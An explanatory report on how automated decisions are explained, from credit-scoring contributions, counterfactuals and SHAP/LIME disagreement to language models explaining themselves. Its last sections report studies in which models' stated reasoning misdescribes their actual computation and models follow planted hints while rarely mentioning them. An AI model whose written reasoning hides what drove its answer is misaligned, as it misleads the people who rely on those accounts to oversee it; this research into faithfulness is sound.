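The main reason for Anna's lower score changes from missed payments to income when she is compared with applicants at her branch instead of applicants in general. Both rows are correct, and neither Anna nor the model has changed. If a letter gives "the main reason" without naming the comparison, the reader can't tell that the reason depends on it.

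*Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance on credit refusals, accepts at least two methods for choosing which reasons to give for a refusal. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

Using simulated credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason for a refusal more than the model's own errors did. They explained 400 refusals in each of five simulated samples, first against a broad group of applicants who had just passed, then against the members of that group whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of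 refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which the researchers knew because they had written it, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants resembles Anna, with one seriously overdue account and 53% of the available credit in use. Compared with the broad group, the overdue account contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in log-odds (a scale for risk), while credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the more similar group also had overdue accounts, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with this group, credit use became the leading reason at 1.14, and the overdue account's contribution fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large, so it doesn't show how much the reasons typically change.

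*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and that the choice of zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. For refusals, Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant close to the pass mark as the reference, since the letter is meant to explain why the lender refused someone rather than approved them. That suits Anna's case, because she needed 40 points, not 53.

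*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), which applies the Shapley method to loan refusals, describes the common practice of comparing a refused applicant with one who has nearly the best possible value on everything. A lender could instead choose a reference separately for each refused applicant, but it may then find it hard to explain to customers why it compared them with different people.

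### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation needs no reference group. It takes the model, Anna's details and the result she wanted, and looks for changes to her details that would have produced that result. She was 6 points short, so any one of these would have been enough:

- One missed payment fewer, for a score of 42
- 10,000 euros more income, for a score of 40
- Three more years at her address, for a score of 40

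Combinations work too. With 5,000 euros more and two more years she would have scored 41.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gave counterfactual explanations their standard form. Such an explanation identifies the variable values that led the system to return a score, and gives other values for those variables that would have led to a different score with everything else constant. Ideally the change in values is as small as possible. The recipient doesn't have to understand the model, and anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by entering the changed values.

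But someone has to decide what "as small as possible" means, because one missed payment, 10,000 euros and three years have no common unit. The 2017 paper leaves the measure open and suggests giving people several counterfactuals. Anna, for example, can't undo a missed payment, so if the bank gave her only that counterfactual, she would learn what decided her case but nothing she could act on.

The search can also produce impossible results. A program that allows fractions of missed payments would find that Anna needed only 1.25 of them to reach 40, although the count must be a whole number. The problem is much worse in image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can flip a model's answer. The changed picture then lies slightly outside the range of real images, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that a counterfactual has to be possible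 as well as close.

A counterfactual leaves out most of the model. If changing an applicant's race would change a bank's decision, the decision depended on race, and a counterfactual about income doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

### Estimating explanations from outside

Anyone who can run an opaque model can change its input and observe the output, even though nobody can trace the model by hand. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods for producing contribution scores, both work this way.

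LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many variations of Anna's application and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, counting the variations closest to her real application more heavily. The weights in this formula are the explanation. The formula may match the model well for applications similar to Anna's but badly for others.

SHAP estimates Shapley values because calculating them exactly requires a score for every combination of inputs, which is 8 combinations for three inputs and over a million for twenty. One version, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a formula to the results, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights used in the fit so that the answer approaches the Shapley values. When a combination leaves out an input, the program fills the gap with values from other people's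 records.

The method can fill the gap with values from all applicants, or only from those who resemble Anna on the inputs it has kept. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two approaches agree in general only if the inputs are independent of each other. Under the second approach, even an input that the model ignores can get a contribution. For example, Anna's rent could get one if rent is correlated with income.

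### How much the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They then compared six methods on four datasets covering defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. When the methods ranked the 11 words that mattered most to a neural network classifying news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite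 method, or did not know how to settle them.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The six included "gradient", which measures how fast the score changes with each input, and "gradient times input", which multiplies that rate by the input's value. For Anna, the first gives 0.6, −8 and 2 for income, missed payments and years, and the second gives 24, −16 and 6. Gradient therefore ranks missed payments first, while gradient times input ranks income first, and neither ranking contains an error. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on the data about defendants.

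Two runs of the same method can give different explanations for the same result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time filling in omitted inputs from a different random sample of 100 records. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with a neural network as the model, the top reason differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, however, the usual top reason stayed first in about 96–97% of runs.

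The contributions barely changed in these experiments, but rankings can change a lot when the top contributions are close together. A letter that lists only the reasons in order doesn't show how close they were. With Anna's contributions of −12, −4 and −3, missed payments would probably stay at the top, but the other two reasons could easily swap places. More computation should also help. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a bank could repeat the explanation several times for each person it refuses.

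Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found nearly the opposite pattern. In all six conditions tested, grouping exact ages into bands changed the contribution SHAP assigned to age by more than it normally varies between runs, yet the rankings hardly changed. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeats. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), most methods agreed closely when the model predicted a number. Two ways of estimating Shapley values often agreed perfectly, as expected if both estimate the same quantity.

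Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, and researchers can rarely check their accuracy because they don't know the true answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested KernelSHAP and LIME on a readable model whose true ranking of inputs by importance was available. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking reached an agreement of 0.87 with the true one, where 1 is perfect. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and about four of its top ten inputs didn't belong there. The test measured importance across the whole model, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations of single results.

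*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A bank using such a model would less often have to deal with conflicting explanations of the same decision, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin thinks that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. Her main argument is that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

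An explanation must also do more than match the model's answers. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a model that includes race could reproduce the scores well and still misdescribe how COMPAS produced them. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

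The first argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. An explanation of one result can claim much less. "With one fewer missed payment, you would have been approved" is exactly true of Anna's case, though it does not reproduce the formula. It is also incomplete, and Rudin separately criticizes explanations that leave out too much to make sense.

Shanklin and colleagues reply instead that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the answer changes. The researchers prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, a lender has to choose a test that fits the purpose and defend that choice. This makes the objection more precise but does not resolve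 it, since the lender could choose whichever test suits its own interests.

Giving up opaque models could also reduce accuracy. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls a general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful categories such as income or age, and reports that the three-rule model predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Loan applications contain this kind of data, so a bank that wants to use an opaque model should have to show that it predicts repayment noticeably better than a readable one.

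A readable model would remove estimation errors, but explaining a result would still require choosing a reference group. Even with Anna's one-line formula of three inputs, the main reason for her result depends on whom the bank compares her with.

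## How a system is described in general, and whether that explains a single case

A bank that doesn't want to choose a reference group for each refused applicant could instead send everyone the same description of its system. That description could range from one sentence about the program's purpose to the complete formula. How much Anna or Ben can work out from it depends on how detailed it is.

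### From a list of inputs to structured documentation

The least informative description lists a system's inputs and its purpose, for example that the bank uses income, payment history and length of residence to estimate who will repay. Anna could check whether the bank has those three facts about her right, and object if the list included something improper. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles grant that a list of inputs without weights allows some checking for errors, but they don't think it is much of an explanation.

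Structured documentation covers far more ground. Developers often publish a *model card*, a short document on what a model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is a much longer catalogue of things an organisation might disclose, arranged in four levels:

- **Context:** effects on society, workers, consumers and the environment
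- **System:** intended purposes, capabilities, limitations, and uses that the developer recommends or rules out
- **Model:** the type of technology, the algorithm, how the developer built the model and what data went into it
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, its biases, and how people prepared it

An organisation picks the entries that suit its case. ISO/IEC say that it may be inappropriate to release some things, such as proprietary source code. Anna's bank could give its formula in the entry on the algorithm. If the bank used an opaque model, the same entry might correctly name the type of neural network, but Anna would learn nothing from it about missed payments.

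Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), call this kind of general information a *model-centric explanation*. Their list of what it can contain resembles the ISO/IEC catalogue and includes the model's purpose, training data, performance and testing. They add simplified accounts of how the model turns inputs into outputs, such as importance rankings and rules that analysts extract from the model. These accounts come closer to being explanations, but they can also mislead people in ways that a list of inputs can't.

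### An importance ranking that is true in general and false for Ben

To rank inputs by overall importance, an analyst typically calculates each input's contribution scores for many applicants and averages their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the signs were kept, the scores for every input in the bank's formula would average to zero, because contributions are measured against the average applicant.

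Suppose applicants differ from the average applicant, in either direction, by an average of 8,000 euros of income, 0.8 missed payments and 2.5 years at their address. Multiplying each difference by its weight in the formula gives the average size of each contribution. The table compares these averages with the contributions for Anna and Ben, measured against the same average applicant as before (45,000 euros, 0.5 missed payments, 5 years).

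| | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size, all applicants | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 2 × 2.5 = 5.0 |
| Anna | −3 | −12 | −4 |
| Ben | 0.6 × (20 − 45) = −15 | −8 × (0 − 0.5) = +4 | 2 × (2 − 5) = −6 |

The bank can truthfully say that missed payments matter most in its scoring overall, followed by years at address and then income. The contributions to Anna's score follow that order, but those to Ben's follow the reverse order, and his payment record raised his score. If the bank gave Ben the overall ranking as the reason for his refusal, the reason would be false. He might look for a missed payment that isn't on his file, when an income about 6,700 euros higher would have got him the loan.

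Ben's clean payment record is common. Missed payments come in whole numbers, so an average of 0.5 missed payments and an average difference of 0.8 are possible only if 80% of applicants have missed none and the other 20% have missed an average of 2.5 each. The top-ranked input therefore adds 4 points for 80% of applicants. It ranks first partly because it subtracts an average of 16 points for the other 20%.

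Ben is unusual because his income is 25,000 euros below average, when the typical difference is 8,000. Selbst and Powles observe that average importance explains a good deal to a typical person and "nothing at all to outliers". In Ben's case, it is misleading. Edwards and Veale give a reason to expect many people like Ben among those who complain. Someone who asks for an explanation probably thinks the result is odd, and people with odd results are more likely than average to have unusual data.

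Rankings have another problem when two inputs carry much the same information, as income and rent often do. If the bank retrained an opaque model, the new model might be equally accurate but rely on rent where the old one relied on income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. The bank could, for example, declare a tie between income and rent, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

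### Stand-in models

An analyst can build a stand-in model, a readable imitation of an opaque one, by running many applications through the original, recording its outputs, and fitting a small set of rules to them. Edwards and Veale call this approach *pedagogical*, because the stand-in learns from the original's outputs, and contrast it with *decompositional* explanations, which examine the original's internal workings. They think companies may find pedagogical explanations easier to accept, since these don't have to reveal trade secrets inside the model.

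As Rudin argued, an imitation must sometimes differ from the original. Suppose an analyst imitates the bank's program with the rule "refuse anyone who has missed two or more payments, and approve everyone else". The rule might match the program's decisions for most applicants. It refuses Anna, as the program did, but it approves Ben, so it can't explain why the program refused him.

The bank could guard against that by checking, before it writes to anyone, whether the stand-in gives the same result as the program for that person. Even then, the rule would give Anna's missed payments as the only reason for the refusal, although 10,000 euros more income would also have got her the loan.

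### Wachter's division and the reply to it

The most informative description is the full formula or code. Anna can use it to work out her own result, which suggests that a good enough system description could make a separate explanation of the result unnecessary. Two groups of scholars argued about this in 2017. Their dispute concerned EU data protection law, but much of it was about what the two kinds of explanation are. A later section covers how courts settled the legal question.

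Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), distinguish explanations of system functionality from explanations of specific decisions. An explanation of system functionality covers the system's logic, significance, expected consequences and general working, including such things as its decision trees and criteria. An explanation of a specific decision covers the rationale, reasons and individual circumstances behind it, including such things as the weighting of features and information about reference groups.

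They also distinguish explanations by timing. After a decision, a lender can explain the system, the decision or both. Before it, they argue, a lender can logically explain only the system, because nobody can know the rationale of a decision that hasn't been made. In their credit-scoring example, the lender can tell an applicant in advance which types of data it considers and how the score may affect her interest rate. It can explain her own score and how it weighted her details only after the decision. They concede that if a lender fully discloses a simple or linear model, people can in principle predict the rationale of a specific decision in advance.

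Selbst and Powles reply that this concession covers far more than Wachter and colleagues suppose. Most models are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output unless the model changes. So in many systems "a complete system-level explanation tells you everything about specific cases", once you have the person's data. They deny that each case has its own rules, since the same rules and weights decide every case. They also reject the timing argument, because a bank can run an applicant's data through the model before it issues a decision, and an applicant with the full model could do the same.

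Selbst and Powles think the division between describing how a system works and explaining a specific result fails even when outputs are partly random. If a system sets probabilities and then picks an outcome at random, the general description already covers everything that can be explained, because the random pick has no reasons behind it. They considered such systems atypical in 2017, but they are less so now that language models commonly choose their words partly at random.

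### Where the reply holds

Selbst and Powles are right in the case of the bank's formula. Anna can calculate her 34 points before she applies and work out what would get her to 40. The formula also shows a flaw in how Wachter and colleagues sorted their examples. They put the weighting of features under specific decisions, but the 8 points for a missed payment are the same for every applicant.

Still, the formula and Anna's details aren't enough for every kind of result explanation. She can work out the trace and the counterfactuals from them, but not the contribution of −12 for missed payments, because that also depends on the average applicant, which isn't in the formula.

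Anna also has to know what the program actually did with her application, and a published formula doesn't guarantee that. The philosopher Kathleen Creel makes the necessary distinctions in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), which is mainly about scientific software:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Anna has it if she knows the formula.
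- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A programmer at the bank might have it.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Creel argues that a person can understand a system's algorithm, its code, or a particular run without understanding the other two. In one of her examples of a problem with a run, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a balloon and corrupt its data. Nobody could find that error by reading the algorithm or the code. Code can also fail to implement the algorithm correctly. Cosmologists discovered coding errors in popular software only when they implemented the same model in two packages and compared the results.

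A bank's errors would be more ordinary. Suppose Anna had missed only one payment and the bank's database had recorded it twice. She would put her true details into the published formula, get 42, and conclude that the bank should have approved her, but the program would have given her 34. To find the mistake, she would need the data the program used in her case, which is roughly what ETSI's run-time logs should record. Selbst and Powles point out that EU law gives people access to their data, which would help Anna if the bank showed her the same data the program used.

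### Where the reply fails

The reply fails for incomplete descriptions, which include everything in this section short of the full formula or code. Selbst and Powles answer that information is "meaningful", the word EU law uses, only if it enables the person to do something, such as contest the decision. A general description that left Ben unable to understand his refusal would therefore not count as meaningful. This may well be the right reading of the law, but it doesn't turn a ranking or a list of inputs into an explanation of Ben's refusal. Selbst and Powles start with a complete description, from which the result can be calculated, and then switch to a "meaningful" one, which explains the result largely because of how they define the word. Wachter and colleagues' distinction still holds for descriptions that are accurate but partial.

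A complete description of a system determines each result but may not explain it to anyone. For a large neural network, the description is unreadable. Creel observes that even someone who traced a smaller network step by step wouldn't know why it gave its answer or how much each artificial neuron contributed. Selbst and Powles accept that many machine learning systems can't be explained in either sense. They claim only that someone who can explain how a system works can also explain its decisions.

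The condition matters because explaining one decision can be easier than explaining the whole system. Edwards and Veale point out that the number of possible combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so explaining a large model as a whole quickly becomes unmanageable. But the model's behavior for cases close to one applicant's may be simple enough to describe. An opaque model could therefore have a usable, if approximate, result explanation even without a usable system description.

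Finally, the system may change. ISO/IEC's taxonomy uses the term *evolutive system* for one whose behaviour can change without an explicit action from its developer, for instance because it keeps learning from new data. Selbst and Powles allow for this with the words "unless the model changes". Suppose the bank's program updates its weights every month, and the description on the website dates from a month when the program took off 5 points for each missed payment. Anna would calculate 20 + 24 − 10 + 6 = 40 and expect a loan. The version that scored her took off 8 points for each missed payment and refused her. The bank could solve this by keeping a description of every version and giving her the right one, but then it would no longer be sending everybody the same description.

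### Explanations that start from the person

Edwards and Veale avoid the argument over timing by asking what an explanation starts from. A model-centric explanation gives everyone the same information. A *subject-centric explanation* starts from one set of details, which can be real or made up, so a bank that gives people access to the model can provide it before or after a decision. They describe several forms, each answering a question that Anna might ask:

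- What changes to my details would have altered the result?
- Which past borrowers in the training data are most like me?
- What are the people like who got similar results?
- How often does the program get people like me wrong?

Only the first of these is clearly a result explanation as this report uses the term. Learning that the program is often wrong about people like her wouldn't tell Anna how it reached 34, though it might be her best argument to the bank.

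Explaining one result can also raise a question about the whole system. Edwards and Veale imagine two refused applicants. One only has to increase a single figure to be accepted. The other falls in an odd region of the model, where raising or lowering either of two figures would lead to acceptance. That second applicant has a correct account of what would change the result, but will probably also want to know why the model has such a region.

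General information is also better for checking that the bank treats everyone by the same procedure. Ben can't tell from his contributions whether the bank scored his neighbour with the same formula. Edwards and Veale mention cryptographic methods that could assure people that a company isn't secretly switching systems between applicants.

### Whether result explanations add up to a system description

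Perhaps someone could go the other way, and collect result explanations until they amount to a description of the system. With the bank's formula, a single one is enough. Anna's letter gives her contributions of −3, −12 and −4 against an average applicant whose details she also knows. Dividing each contribution by the difference behind it recovers the weights:

- Income: −3 ÷ (40 − 45) = 0.6
- Missed payments: −12 ÷ (2 − 0.5) = −8
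- Years at address: −4 ÷ (3 − 5) = 2

Subtracting her points from her score of 34 leaves the starting figure of 20, which gives her the whole formula. But this only works because she knows the score is a weighted sum. If the bank also took 30 points off anyone with more than five missed payments, her letter would be the same.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that without that kind of knowledge, a single explanation guarantees very little. The theorem applies to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the result and the reference. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would have on its own.

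Imagine that someone sees the contributions for one person and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near that person. One might be that slightly more income would raise her score, and the other that it would lower it. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the other is true. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the person's method of choosing does worst. For any method of choosing that relies only on the contributions, the theorem states that

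specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so nobody can guarantee to do better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range in question. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two suggested ways inside that range and follow a simple bent line outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but a model that must be linear, like the bank's, does not.

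A model with one input shows why. If a score depends only on income and Anna's score is 12 points below average, her income contributes −12, because it accounts for the whole gap. This is true whether the score rises or falls as income increases near her level.

Because the worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether contributions revealed which way to change an input, and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that consider only inputs similar to the person's, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. Credit scoring uses tabular data, so the choice of method could matter a good deal there.

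Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the question from one explanation to many. They begin with all the models that a person considers possible and that fit the results she has seen. An explanation rules some of these out. They call it *informative* if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of answers on a random sample of other cases. By this test, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even after any finite number of explanations. This is because a sufficiently complex model can satisfy each explanation by adjusting its behaviour in a tiny region, which leaves its behaviour elsewhere unconstrained.

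The test requires certainty, which makes that result less discouraging. After a thousand similar letters from the bank, Anna might reasonably think a hidden rule unlikely, even though she couldn't exclude it. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future research.

They also found an exception among counterfactuals. If the bank guarantees that a counterfactual is the *nearest* change that would alter the decision, Anna learns about a whole region, because she knows she would still be refused after any smaller change. Search programs used in practice rarely offer that guarantee, since they find a change that works but not necessarily the smallest one.

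Running the model many times is more reliable than collecting contributions. To test whether a model responds to an input, Bilodeau and colleagues try *n* random values within a range δ and check whether the score ever moves by more than ε. If the score can't change faster than some rate L, the probability of missing a real response is at most (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ. When 2ε/Lδ is 0.1, 22 tries bring it below 10%. The number of runs rises steeply with the number of inputs, and their example with ten inputs needs roughly 20,000, which a bank or an auditor could manage but Anna couldn't.

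Even this test requires knowing the limit L, which is a general fact about the model. Günther and colleagues conclude from their results that whoever provides an explanation should also say how simple or stable the model is. Anna's bank could do this by adding one sentence to her letter, telling her that the score is a weighted sum of three figures.

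## What counts as an explanation when the system is a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and write their own one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model can therefore write an explanation of its own decision, whereas somebody else has to explain why the bank's formula refused Anna. Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a language model, and the model refuses her too. If she asks why, it might write that two missed payments suggested she would struggle with a new loan.

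That reply looks like a result explanation because it is about Anna and cites her file. But the model's training text included many accounts of why banks refuse people. It could have written the same sentence from those accounts, whatever happened when it processed her application. Anna would then have something closer to the leaflet with her own details filled in, and she couldn't tell the difference by reading it. MYCIN's replies didn't have this problem, since the program looked up the rules it had used.

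### The addition example

The clearest case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

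The researchers also traced the activity inside the model and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same paths when they traced the answer again in the conversation where they asked for an explanation.

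The model's account was partly right, since it does seem to have memorised the sum of 6 and 9. But the traced paths contain no carried 1 and no column of tens, and the account leaves out the estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Training adjusted the model's internals until its answers were correct, which produced the parallel paths. The model learned to *explain* addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the schoolbook method. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, makes a similar point about models' written reasoning, which sounds like a tutor describing how one might solve a problem.

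So the model presented general knowledge about addition as a report on itself. The explanation was a good justification but a poor rationale. This hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can use the schoolbook method to confirm that 95 is correct. But Anna can't check her refusal that way. The reasons in her letter could all be sensible even if the decision depended on her postcode.

### How researchers trace a single answer

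Individual neurons in a language model are hard to read, because each one typically does several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues get around this with a more readable imitation of the model, a method set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The steps are roughly these:

1. They train a *replacement model* to reproduce the activity of the original's neurons with 30 million *features*, few of which are active at any time.
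2. They label features by looking at the texts that activate them. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they copy the original's *attention* patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They also add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
4. They draw a graph of which features affected which others on the way to the answer, remove the minor ones, and group related features by hand.
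5. They return to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes an imitation of the model, which can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. One test used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model evidently used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a parallel shortcut.

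The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also can't show how the model computes where to direct its attention, because step 3 copies the result.

A graph like this is a result explanation. It applies to one prompt, since the attention patterns and error terms change with every prompt, but parts of it can recur on other prompts. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction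 changed to 1998.

That is good evidence that the model reuses this mechanism, but each claim of reuse needs its own test. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in one rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before the model started the second line. They found planned words like this in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features they used may have missed some of the planning. Either way, the graph for the rabbit poem doesn't establish how the model writes poems in general.

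### Mechanisms that hold across inputs

Other researchers look for mechanisms that cover a whole type of task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this work, describes the main approach as finding *circuits*, groups of components that work together across a network's layers to produce a behaviour. A circuit for addition would be part of a system description, and it should apply to sums that nobody has typed in yet. The survey traces this goal to the early 1990s, when researchers described a network's processing of a sentence as a series of moves between a limited number of states.

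If two different circuits both account for a behaviour, it isn't clear which of them explains it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often several circuits account for the same behaviour, using networks small enough to try the possibilities one by one.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. You can check that at least one input is true and then rule out that both are, or you can check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. These methods always give the same results, so only the network's internals could show which one it uses.

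The researchers tried both of the field's usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logical steps, or 45,543 across all the circuits.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. A match is perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

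Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

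Anna's bank had a mild version of this problem when rewriting its formula turned her payment history from a deduction into a credit without changing her score. In these small networks, looking inside the system didn't settle which explanation was the real one, even under strict causal tests, and neither did preferring the simplest explanation.

Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models and that the problem might not carry over, but they think someone would then have to show why. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. That seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix an error, but less satisfactory for Anna if she wants to know whether the bank's program used her postcode and two equally good explanations differ on this.

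Their experiments are a reason to state the addition result carefully, even though they didn't cover the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues use. The tracing is good evidence that the estimate and the last-digit lookup contribute to the answer, but it doesn't rule out that another description of the same network, perhaps one that includes carrying a 1, would pass similar tests.

### Reasoning written before the answer

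Claude explained its sum after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one, so this text can contribute to the answer, which a later explanation can't. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that the third side is 13 cm and then add the sides to get 30 cm. If it needed the 13 to reach the 30, the text is a partial record of the calculation.

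Researchers often treat a language model's chain of thought as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, 17 of 27 did.

Barez and colleagues think this is a mistake. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include all the relevant causes. For each condition, they cite experiments in which it fails. In one, a model gave the third side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change, so its written steps don't lead to its answer. In another, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still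 answered 12, so it hadn't relied on that step.

Tests of the remaining condition, disclosure, often use planted hints. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes one of the best-known, a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. If a model changes its answer to the hinted one, the hint presumably caused the change, and researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The models often followed the hints but frequently didn't mention them. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

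The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' responses to ordinary test questions, such as a model arguing for the same answer to two questions when that answer can't be right for both. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Barez and colleagues suspect that the cause lies partly in how these models work. A model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the answer, recognise it from the multiplication table and calculate it, all at the same time. A written explanation goes one step at a time, so it usually presents only one of these routes. They concede that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models.

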